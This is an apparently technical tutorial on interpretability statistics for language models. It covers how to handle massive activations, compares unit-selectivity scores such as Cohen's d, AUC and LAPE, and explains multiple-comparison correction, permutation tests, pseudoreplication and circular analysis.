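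**Rescaling each dimension** by its standard deviation can remove nearly all the ordinary variation in a dimension with extreme values. In the example, the affected dimension has a standard deviation of about 298, so dividing by it shrinks the ordinary variation from 1 to about 0.003. The dimension stays in the analysis but shows little except which tokens are affected. Dividing by a measure that ignores extremes, such as the interquartile range, preserves the ordinary variation but leaves the value of 3,000 almost as large as before.

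Rescaling each token's vector to the same length avoids this problem. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, offer it as an option for PCA because a few very long vectors can hide the structure among the others. It does not suit every purpose. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B failed to capture 47% of the variance outside PC1 with a version of this rescaling, and 32% without it in the same experiment.

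**Projecting out PC1** means subtracting from each centred vector x its component along the unit-length PC1 direction v, which leaves x − (v · x)v. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the remainder and added the PC1 component back afterwards. In the models whose most important features had been less reproducible than average, the proportion of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

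They also measured how replacing each token's value along PC1 with an average affects the model's loss (its average prediction error). In Llama-3.1-8B, using the overall average raised the loss from 2.600 to 4.610, but using the average for the token's position left it at 2.600. So almost everything Llama uses from PC1 depends only on position, and an analysis of content can safely ignore it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position average still raised the loss from 2.578 to 4.437, probably because the model's massive activations do not stay at fixed positions.

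Projecting out PC1 makes sense only where massive activations dominate it. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains just 11% of the variance, and removing it did not make the autoencoder's features more reproducible. PC1 may well represent something of interest in that layer.

For selectivity scores, filtering tokens by vector length is probably the best default because it leaves every unit available for testing. For PCA, both the length filter and the projection are worth running. If the remaining components differ substantially between the two, the finding depends on which method is used.

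### Artefacts or specialised units?

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, argue that extreme dimensions arise because the model specialises, rather than being artefacts, and that each has a meaning people can recognise. Their main experiments used exam questions from 57 subjects and Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model with 2,304 dimensions.

For each subject, they averaged each dimension's activations over all the tokens in a question and took the absolute value. They then averaged over 50 questions and all layers, and kept the 100 dimensions with the highest averages. To check this list, they set each dimension to zero, one at a time, and measured accuracy on 50 other questions. On average, the list contained 89% of the roughly ten dimensions that reduced accuracy most when set to zero. A random list of 100 would contain about 4% of them.

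Size is therefore a good guide to which dimensions the model depends on, but a much weaker guide to specialisation, because the score is calculated without comparing subjects. Dimension 334 ranks first for biology, mathematics, computer science and chemistry. Eight of the top ten dimensions for biology are also in the top ten for mathematics, and the first four are the same, in the same order.

The token-level results support the same conclusion. In two biology and two mathematics questions, dimension 334 has a value of 2,043.9 at the opening marker and 325.6 at the next word, "The". These values must be identical across the questions because later text cannot affect them. The opening marker does not account for the whole score, since the dimension also exceeds 100 at many ordinary tokens. But the dimension's value is nearly the same at the word "biology" (147.3) as at the word "mathematics"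 (146.6). Roh and colleagues interpret the dimension as marking domain and topic. If so, it marks topics in general, and a score based on each domain's share of the response would not assign it to either subject.

The damage from zeroing such a dimension doesn't show specialisation either, because removing a constant that the whole network relies on should hurt performance in every subject. Delisle and Tan's results for Gemma-2-2B, the base version of the same model, support this explanation. Setting PC1 to its overall average raised the loss from 3.004 to 3.188, but setting PC1 to its average at each position raised the loss only to 3.007. The comparison is indirect because they tested one direction on Wikipedia text, not single dimensions on exam questions.

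Roh and colleagues have better evidence for some less extreme dimensions. For example, dimension 2106 has a variance of 80 on biology questions and 34 on mathematics questions, and its most active tokens in biology include "ATP" and "phosphorylation". Its highest values in the example questions are below 50, so they don't meet the definition of massive activations.

They also compared zeroing a subject's own dimensions with zeroing another subject's dimensions of the same rank. At rank 5, accuracy fell by 3.37 percentage points with the subject's own dimension and by 1.89 points with the other subject's. Slightly more than half of the damage is therefore general, and the rest suggests some specialisation. The comparison starts at rank 3, so it does not test the top two dimensions, such as 334. On the current evidence, the massive dimensions mostly do general work for the network, while some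 of the moderately large ones respond to particular domains.

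## Scoring how selective a unit is

After pooling and filtering, each unit has one activation per text. A selectivity score reduces these activations to a single number, so a researcher can rank hundreds of thousands of units. Researchers commonly use several scores, which can rank the same units in opposite orders.

Suppose we record three units on 200 code texts, the target, and 200 legal texts, the control.

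| Unit | Mean on code | Mean on law | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 on both |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.6 on both |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 1.96 on code, 0 on law |

The activations of units A and B follow bell curves. Unit C has an activation of 10 on eight of the code texts (4%) and exactly 0 on every other text.

### Scores that compare averages

In the formulas below, μ is a mean, s a standard deviation and n a number of texts, with subscript 1 for the target and 2 for the control.

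The simplest score is the mean difference, μ₁ − μ₂. It can take any value, and 0 means no preference. The score depends on each unit's scale, so doubling all of a unit's activations doubles its score, even though the unit separates code from law no better than before. Ranking by mean difference therefore favours units with large activations, such as the outlier dimensions of the residual stream.

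Welch's t divides the difference by its standard error, which is roughly how far the difference would vary from one sample of texts to another:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For unit A, t is 1.0 / √(4/200 + 4/200) = 1.0 / 0.2 = 5.0. Unit B has 0.18 / 0.06 = 3.0, and unit C has 0.40 / 0.139 = 2.9. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t and kept those with the highest positive values. The score has no limits and grows with the number of texts. With 2,000 texts per side, unit A's t would be 15.8, although the unit itself has not changed. So t is useful for judging whether a difference exceeds chance, but poor for comparing studies of different sizes.

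Cohen's d divides the difference by the spread of the activations themselves:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two variances, weighted by sample size. Like t, d has no limits and is 0 for no preference, but it doesn't grow with the number of texts. For the three units, d is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.29. Units B and C have almost the same d, although one shifts slightly across all code texts and the other responds strongly to eight of them.

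When both sets contain n texts, t = d√(n/2), so t and d rank the units in the same order. AlKhamissi and colleagues had 240 texts in each set, so they would have selected the same units with either score.

Some studies use variants of d. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of all prompts, and treats neurons with negative scores as candidates for removal. The gap between the two groups increases that standard deviation, so the score cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. In that case, it equals twice the Pearson correlation between the unit's activation and a label of 1 for target prompts and 0 for control prompts.

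The selectivity index divides the difference by the sum of the means instead:

index = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

If activations cannot be negative, the index runs from −1 to 1. A unit three times as active on the target as on the control has an index of 0.5. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* took the class with the highest mean as the target and all other classes as the control, so its index runs from 0 to 1. A unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Its results were similar with mutual information, which does count such units.

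Domain share extends the idea to any number of domains. It is the unit's mean activation in one domain divided by the sum of its means in all domains:

share = μ₁ / (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_K)

The share runs from 0 to 1, and a unit with no preference among K domains has a share of 1/K. Armstrong and colleagues compared four domains at a time (1/K = 0.25) and counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share was above 0.60. About 1% of neurons exceeded that threshold for languages and code, and none did for academic subjects. With only two domains, the index equals twice the share minus 1, so the two scores carry the same information.

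Neither the index nor the share depends on how much activations vary from text to text. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* therefore reports a share alongside d′, the neuroscientists' counterpart of Cohen's d. Unlike the share, d′ takes variation into account, but it doesn't show how strong the responses are.

Papers also use "selectivity index" to mean different things. In the zebra finch study, it is the two-way share, where 0.5 means no preference. In *Transient feedforward communication between somatosensory and premotor cortex supports goal-directed behavior*, it is a rescaled area under the ROC curve. AlKhamissi and colleagues compute it for a whole layer by summing 1 − p over the units with a significant preference for language, then dividing by the total number of units in the layer. Each term in the sum lies between 0.95 and 1, so their index is close to the fraction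 of units that pass the significance test.

### Scores that use ranks or counts

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the score Agarwal used for probes. Here it is applied to a single unit's activations, with ties counted as half. It runs from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5. For unit C, a randomly drawn code text has a 4% chance of having an activation of 10, which is higher than that of any legal text. The other 96% of draws are ties, so the AUC is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so it would be the same if unit C reached 0.1 or 1,000 instead of 10.

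Average precision also sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation. For each target text, we calculate what fraction of the texts ranked at or above it are target texts, and then we average those fractions. A perfect unit scores 1, while a unit that ranks the texts at random scores roughly the proportion of target texts in the sample, here 0.5. Suau and colleagues used this score to find their detector units. They counted a concept as acquired by the model if its best unit reached 0.997, or 0.985 for the harder concepts that required distinguishing two senses of a word. They chose these cut-offs because the resulting counts best tracked the models' performance on standard language tasks.

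A different approach is to count how often a unit is active. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, for models that handle several languages. For each neuron, they measured pₖ, the proportion of tokens in language k for which the activation is above zero. They divided these proportions by their total so that they sum to 1, which gives p′ₖ, and calculated the entropy:

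LAPE = −(p′₁ log p′₁ + … + p′_K log p′_K)

The score is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language, and log K if it is equally often active in all K languages (1.95 for seven languages). Low scores therefore mean high selectivity. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

LAPE depends only on the ratios between the proportions, so a neuron that is active on one French token in a million and never in another language gets a perfect score of 0. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required a minimum activation probability in at least one language. They set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all the probabilities they measured, which was 0.515 in Llama 2 70B. In that model, it excludes any neuron that is active on fewer than half the tokens of the language it responds to most, even if the neuron is never active in another language.

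The scores for the three example units are:

| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Welch's t | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Cohen's d | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Selectivity index | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Domain share | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Average precision | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Activation entropy (low = selective) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

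### Why the order reverses

Welch's t and Cohen's d divide the same difference in means by the spread of the activations, while the index divides it by their overall level. Unit A has a low index because it is fairly active on legal texts too. Unit B has a high index because its mean on legal texts is almost 0, even though the difference of 0.18 is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.6. Unit C has the maximum index, 1.0, because it is never active on legal texts. Its index would be the same if it responded to only one code text out of 200.

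The AUC of unit C is close to chance because the unit is inactive on 192 of the 200 code texts, as it is on legal texts. If unit C is active, the text is code, but if it is inactive, we learn almost nothing about the text. Whether to call it a code unit depends on which of these facts matters for the claim.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found disagreements of this kind in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They scored each unit by both the selectivity index and precision, defined here as the share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Of 2,239 units in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

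Even units that did well on both scores missed most of their class. One had an index of 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the data, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was low enough to catch most monarchs, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. Monarchs made up 0.17% of the images, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than correct detections. Gale and colleagues concluded that the network had no object detectors in its hidden layers. They admit that this depends on how strictly one defines an object detector, but the unit does not work as a general butterfly detector.

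*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) offers an explanation for part of the gap between the two scores. Its experiments trained image networks to have more or less selective units, as measured by the index. Precision mostly rose and fell with the index, but the relationship became less consistent when the pressure towards selectivity was strong. The paper suggests this happened because a unit can reach the maximum index by being almost always inactive, which does not guarantee high precision. For example, unit C's top 60 texts would be the eight code texts that activate it and 52 drawn at random from the ties, for a precision of about 0.56.

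### When activations can be negative

AlexNet's hidden units cannot have negative activations, but residual-stream units and the neurons of Llama-type MLPs can. Negative activations can give the index the wrong sign. If a unit averages −1 on code and −2 on law, its activation is higher on code, but its index is (−1 + 2) / (−1 − 2) = −0.33, which would indicate a preference for law.

The index is also unstable when the two means nearly cancel. Unit B's mean on law has a standard error of about 0.04, so a new sample of legal texts could easily give −0.02 instead of 0.02. The index would then be 0.22 / 0.18 = 1.22, above its supposed maximum of 1. Neuroscience papers have handled the same problem in different ways. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* shows values beyond 1 or −1 as 1 or −1, and for the noisiest recordings uses the difference divided by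 the pooled standard deviation instead. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* excludes estimates where total activity is very low or the confidence interval is too wide. Excluding unstable estimates is better than clipping them, because a clipped value of 1 looks like perfect selectivity.

Taking absolute values first, as Armstrong and colleagues did, keeps the share between 0 and 1 but changes what the score measures. A unit with an activation of 3 on every code text and −3 on every legal text separates them perfectly, yet its share is 0.5. Unit B's share falls from 0.91 to 0.51 because its activations are scattered almost evenly around zero in both domains. Unit A's falls from 0.67 to 0.57, so it now ranks above unit B. This ranking is more sensible in this example, since unit B hardly distinguishes code from law. Researchers should say which version they used.

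Mean difference, t, d, AUC and average precision all work with negative values. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), for instance, calculates average precision from the inputs to the MLP's nonlinearity. These are often negative, but average precision depends only on their order.

LAPE depends on the sign because it treats everything at or below zero as inactive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of neuron that this misses. One is positive in every language but has much higher values in some than in others. The other is negative in every language, with values in English that are clearly separate from the rest. The paper's alternative is to compare the whole distributions by their overlap coefficient:

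overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

Here p and q are the densities of the activation value v in two languages. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. It is 0.80, 0.88 and 0.96 for the example units, so it ranks them in the same order as t.

The difference matters most for English. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of six other languages, and speculated that the model's dominant language needs fewer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 2026 paper replaced the activations of English neurons with their averages in other languages. This had no measurable effect when the neurons were selected by entropy, but it substantially damaged the model's English when they were selected by overlap. The entropy score may well have missed many English neurons in Llama 2 70B too.

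The overlap method also stayed effective on the product of the two expanded vectors, which many studies record, but the entropy scores became much less effective there. This makes sense because the sign of a product depends on both factors, so a positive value no longer means the neuron is "on".

### When there are many domains

With many domains, the index can be close to 1 for a unit that is not specific to any one of them. Suppose a unit responds equally to two of 1,000 classes and to nothing else. Its mean activation over the other 999 classes is about 0.001 times its highest class mean, so the index is 0.998. The unit's share is only 0.5, which reflects its equal response to the second class.

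The share depends on how finely the researcher divides the domains. A unit with a mean of 7 on code and 1 on each of three other domains has a share of 0.7 for code. If we split code into Python and Java and the unit responds equally to both, its share for each is 7/17, or 0.41, which is below the 0.60 threshold. A unit that responds equally to two domains can have a share of at most 0.5 for either, so a neuron that responds to science in general would miss the threshold in a comparison that lists biology, chemistry and physics separately.

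A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the number of domains grows, so papers that use the same threshold with different numbers of domains are not applying the same standard. A share of 0.60 means that the unit is 1.5 times as active in the chosen domain as in all the others combined. With two domains, the unit must therefore be 1.5 times as active in the chosen domain as in the other. With four, it must be 4.5 times as active as its average in the others, and with ten, 13.5 times.

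LAPE handles shared neurons more flexibly, but this can make the label "language-specific" misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B, but the counts for individual languages add up to 34,527, so the average neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also assigns some neurons to several languages, and does so deliberately because related languages share features.

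The overlap method looks for groups of languages directly. For each neuron, it splits the languages into two groups so that the distributions in one overlap as little as possible with those in the other. It selects the neuron if even the most similar pair from opposite groups overlaps little enough, and assigns it to the smaller group. In Llama 3.1 8B, 93% of the neurons it associated with Chinese belonged to a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese together, so a search for neurons specific to Chinese alone would have missed them.

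Tsvilodub and colleagues rank a unit by its weakest contrast. This rule also works with d or AUC when a claim compares one domain with several others, and it prevents a large contrast with one domain from hiding a small contrast with another.

### When domains differ in size

If we merge several control domains, the largest one dominates the average. Suppose the control set has 1,000 news articles and 50 maths texts, and a unit averages 2 on code, 2 on maths and 0 on news. Its mean over all control texts is 0.095, which gives an index of 0.91 for code. Weighting the two control domains equally raises the control mean to 1 and lowers the index to 0.33. Equal weights are usually better, because the number of texts per domain often reflects only what was easy to collect.

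Cohen's d can change with sample size even if every domain's activations stay the same. If we add legal texts to unit C's control set until there are 20,000, all with an activation of 0, the pooled standard deviation falls from 1.39 to 0.20. Unit C's d then rises from 0.29 to 2.05, while Welch's t stays at 2.9. The d rises because the pooled formula weights each variance by its sample size. The version of d′ in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* takes the plain average of the two variances, so it would stay at 0.29. Another solution is to draw random subsets of equal size, as the study of tuft dendrites did.

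Average precision depends heavily on the ratio of target to control texts. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of target texts and 1% of control texts. With 100 texts of each kind, 90 of the 91 texts that activate it are target texts. If there are 10,000 control texts instead, only 90 of the 190 are. Suau and colleagues allowed between 100 and 1,000 sentences on each side, so a unit unrelated to the concept could score from 0.09 to 0.91, depending on the concept. A cut-off of 0.95 is therefore much easier to reach for concepts with many more target sentences than control sentences.

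AUC does not change with the proportion of target texts, which helps when comparing domains but is a weakness when the target is rare. Suppose a unit activates equally on 50 Python texts and 50 Java texts, and is inactive on 9,900 texts that are not code. As a Python detector, it has an AUC of 0.997, because it is inactive on nearly all the non-Python texts. Its average precision is 0.5, a clear sign that "Python" is too narrow a label.

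Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this weakness. They took image and language units with known or well-matched concepts and removed half of the concept's labels at random, which should lower any sensible score. AUC fell noticeably for only 53% of units and the mean difference for 60%, compared with 99% for both average precision and Pearson correlation. When they added as many random labels as there were correct ones, all four scores fell for more than 95% of units. The failures came mainly from concepts that are rare in the data. The paper calculates AUC and average precision in both directions, and the results here are for the versions it calls "inverse".

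The metrics were also compared on units with a known function, such as the output units of a classifier, to see whether correct descriptions scored higher than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, AUC 0.76, the mean difference 0.70 and average precision 0.69. Average precision may have done badly because its chance level depends on how common each concept is, and this test compares scores across concepts. It therefore seems safer for ranking units on one concept than for comparing concepts.

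### Which score suits which claim

Cohen's d is the best default for showing that a unit responds more to one domain than another. It works with negative activations, doesn't grow with the number of texts, and gives the same ranking as Welch's t or the correlation when the two sets are equal in size. When the sizes differ, the version of d that uses a plain average of the two variances is safer. Welch's t is the right statistic for the significance test.

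A study that claims a unit can identify a domain should report the unit's AUC or average precision on new texts. AUC suits a balanced choice between two domains. Average precision is more informative if the target domain is rare in practice, as long as the study also reports the proportion of target texts.

The domain share or the index is suitable for testing whether a unit is active almost exclusively in one domain. Both need non-negative activations and a minimum level of activity, along with the proportion of target texts that activate the unit. That proportion would show the problem with unit C. Entropy is suitable for testing whether a neuron is active in only a few of many languages or domains, while overlap is better when the strength or sign of the activation matters.

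A paper should also plot the individual activations in each domain for the few units it discusses by name, as Gale and colleagues did for their butterfly unit. Such a plot makes it easy to tell a small shift from a rare strong response.

None of these scores can show that the model needs a unit. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) switched off neurons that LAPE had selected for a language in Llama 2 7B, and scores on exam-style questions in that language fell less than when they switched off random neurons.

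## Testing whether selectivity exceeds chance

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least as extreme as the one observed. For one unit and a set of independent texts, the calculation is standard. The estimate is badly wrong when a researcher searches more than a hundred thousand units, counts every token as a separate observation, or reports scores from the same texts used to select the units.

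### Testing one unit

The null hypothesis for a unit is that its average activation is the same on code as on legal text, across all the texts the samples could have come from. The test statistic, usually Welch's t, measures how far the data depart from the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed value, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true.

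In the previous section's example, with 200 texts on each side, unit A had a t of 5.0 (p ≈ 0.0000009) and unit B had a t of 3.0 (p ≈ 0.003). Unit B's p-value means that an unselective unit would get a t at least this extreme about three times in a thousand, not that unit B has a 0.3% chance of being unselective.

### Testing 131,072 units

A probability of three in a thousand produces many false positives when the search covers 131,072 units, as in the block outputs of Llama 3 8B. If none of them distinguished code from law, about 380 would still do at least as well as unit B by chance, and about 6,550 would pass the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

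In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The test ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and correlated each principal component in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the model had learned nothing. The paper deliberately does not correct for multiple comparisons, and says these correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

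The strictest corrections control the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false hit among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. Here a unit would need a p-value below 0.00000038, or a t above about 5.2, so unit A falls just short of the threshold.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target: the expected share of false hits among all the hits. Their procedure, for a target share of 5% and m tests, is:

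1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Select that unit and every unit ranked above it in the list.

With ten units, it could go like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
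| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | No | No |

The third unit misses its own limit but still passes because the fourth meets its limit. With a cut-off of 0.019, ten unselective units would produce 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 hits on average, which is 4.75% of the four hits found. With a cut-off of 0.028, the estimate would be 0.28 out of five hits, or 5.6%, which is too high. Six units would pass without correction, while Bonferroni would keep only the first two.

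If no unit is selective, every hit is false, and Benjamini and Hochberg note that the false discovery rate then equals the familywise rate. A study of pure noise would therefore report one or more units only about 5% of the time. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version of the procedure works under any correlation, but for 131,072 tests it makes every p-value limit about 12 times smaller. The false discovery rate suits claims about a population of units, since a few false members do little harm. A paper that singles out one unit should use the familywise rate.

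### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test finds out what chance would produce by breaking the link between texts and domains. It relies on exchangeability, which Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, define as the assumption that rearranging the data would not change their joint distribution if the null hypothesis were true. The version that controls the familywise error rate uses the maximum statistic:

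1. Calculate t for every unit with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels "code" and "law" among the 400 texts, keeping 200 of each.
3. Recalculate t for every unit and record only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. For each unit, count the shuffles whose maximum was at least as large as the unit's own t, ignoring its sign. The corrected p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + number of shuffles).

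If 30 of the 999 maxima reach 5.0, unit A has a corrected p-value of 31/1,000 = 0.031. The added 1 counts the true labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of shuffles. Even 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05 (1/21 = 0.048), though more shuffles give finer p-values.

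The test needs the maximum statistic because the researcher is searching all units for the best one. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that with any smaller value, another unit could have a larger statistic, and the test would not account for that possibility.

The permutation method also accounts for correlations between units, which the Bonferroni correction does not. For example, coordinate 17 of the residual stream changes only partly from one block to the next, so its 32 tests overlap. If every coordinate kept the same value through all the blocks, there would be only 4,096 different tests, and the Bonferroni threshold for t would fall from about 5.2 to about 4.4. Each shuffle applies to all units at once and preserves their correlations, so the permutation threshold falls depending on how much the tests overlap. Unit A can therefore pass the permutation test after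 failing Bonferroni.

Winkler and colleagues stress that the statistic needs a similar distribution everywhere when there is no effect. Raw mean differences don't meet this requirement. A few units with massive activations would supply the maximum in almost every shuffle, and the resulting threshold would be too high to detect selectivity in the other units. Dividing by the standard error, as the t-statistic does, largely avoids this problem.

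Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a separate permutation p-value for each unit is less practical. With 999 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.001. With 131,072 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit reaches 0.001 only at rank 2,622, so the procedure would select either no units or at least 2,622.

For matched pairs, the shuffle must swap labels only within each pair. The number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be. Eight pairs allow 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) runs such a test only if there are at least eight distinct pairs for selection and another eight for evaluation, and otherwise records the result as untestable.

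### Rules that always return the same number of units

Many studies keep a fixed fraction of units instead of applying the threshold. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the top 1% by t-value, which is always 1,311 of the 131,072 units. The same rule would select 1,311 units from pure noise. Each would look significant on its own, with a t-value above about 2.3, because 1% of a bell curve lies above that point. The size of the set is therefore no evidence that a specialised group of units exists.

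Likewise, Armstrong and colleagues chose which neurons to switch off by taking a fixed fraction of all neurons, ranked by how far their domain share exceeded an even split. This rule selects as many neurons for an academic subject, where none was strongly selective, as for a programming language.

A fixed fraction is still useful for comparing models or domains, because switching off more units usually does more damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a good compromise by keeping only units that were significant after correction, up to a limit of 1% of all units. Their strictest localiser, which combined two sets of stories, often selected fewer than 1%, which a plain top-1% rule would have hidden. However, their ranking ignores the sign of t, so a selected unit may respond less to social reasoning than to the control texts.

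A study that selects a fixed fraction of neurons should try several fractions. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the percentage of neurons in either set that were in both. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With the top 0.05%, the figures were 12.8% and 2.4%. They tested the difference by shuffling which tasks belonged to which domain 10,000 times, and it was significant at every cut-off they tried. This tests the claim about domains directly, and selecting a fixed number of neurons per task cannot produce this difference by itself.

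### Tokens from the same document

So far, each text has supplied one activation per unit. Suppose a researcher skips pooling and runs the t-test on every token of 200 documents, each 500 tokens long. That looks like 100,000 observations, but tokens in the same document share a topic, an author and a style. If the activations of any two tokens in a document have a correlation of ρ, then N tokens in documents of length m carry as much information about the average as this many independent tokens:

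N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.05 gives an effective sample size of 100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 3,900. The standard error is then too small by a factor of √25.95, which makes t about five times too large.

About 70% of unselective units would have a p-value below 0.05. Even after a Bonferroni correction for the number of units, about 32% of these unselective units, or some 42,000, would be significant. The correlation also varies between units and is probably highest for those that follow topic or style, so the inflation is worst for the units most likely to interest a researcher.

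Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to be sure.

The remedy is to test or permute whole documents. Averaging a unit's activations within each document leaves 200 numbers per unit, and a t-test on those is sound if the documents are independent. A permutation test should likewise shuffle labels between documents, so that everything in a document keeps the same label. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes the same rule for brain scans, where whole people are exchangeable but successive scans of one person are not. Winkler and colleagues add that swapping whole blocks of raw observations requires blocks of equal size. Documents rarely have equal lengths,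 which is another reason to average first.

Documents can depend on one another too. Files from one software project share conventions, so it may be better to shuffle labels between whole projects than between files. In the extreme case, as in the study by Armstrong and colleagues, all the code comes from one dataset and all the English from another. We can then assign the labels to whole datasets in only two ways, and adding documents from the same datasets cannot show that the difference would hold for new ones.

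Shuffling single tokens is too lenient a test for chance results. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* looks for neurons in two models that are each other's closest match on the same text. Shuffling the token positions in one model reduced the number of matches to roughly 20 to 100, so the procedure finds few matches when the tokens are unrelated. But the shuffle also broke up every document, which removed the slow changes in topic that could make two unrelated neurons correlate. Shuffling whole documents of equal length would be a harder test and might leave more matches.

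Researchers can also measure the false-positive rate of a complete analysis. *INTENSE* (2026) did this for neurons in mice, using recordings in which any real link between activity and behaviour had been broken. In one version, it shifted the behaviour in time by 25–75% of the recording, which keeps the order within each series almost intact. In another, it paired one mouse's neurons with a different mouse's behaviour. The full procedure produced 0.45 and 0.60 false hits per 1,000 tests, below the intended rate of 1. For some variables, including the animal's position, the rate was higher than intended in at least one version, which is not apparent from the overall rates. The equivalent for a language model is to run the whole analysis, including the token filter and pooling, on shuffled document labels and count the hits.

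### Selecting and measuring on the same texts

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for using the same data to select units and to measure their responses. Plotting how strongly the top units respond to the texts used to select them is an example. Some units reach the top because random variation favoured them in those texts, so measuring them on the same texts overstates their selectivity.

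With 200 texts per side, the top 1% of pure-noise units have an average t of about 2.67. Since d = t√(2/n), their average Cohen's d is about 0.27, but the same units average zero in fresh texts. This inflation is much larger in small samples. With ten stories per side, as in the theory-of-mind localiser, the same calculation gives an average d of about 1.35, which is above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call a large effect.

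Real effects shrink as well, as happened when Wu and colleagues tested their most selective neurons on new items.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that splitting the data into training and test halves does not prevent the error if the split comes after selection. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select the voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, that differed between any two conditions. They then split the scans into two halves, trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the object category and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test half, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for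 the category fell to about 75% and remained significant.

Selecting and testing on the same data can produce false positives even when the selection is corrected for multiple tests. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. They located the region with a corrected contrast between A and D, then compared A with B in the same data. The comparison was falsely significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 runs, because the selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the response to A.

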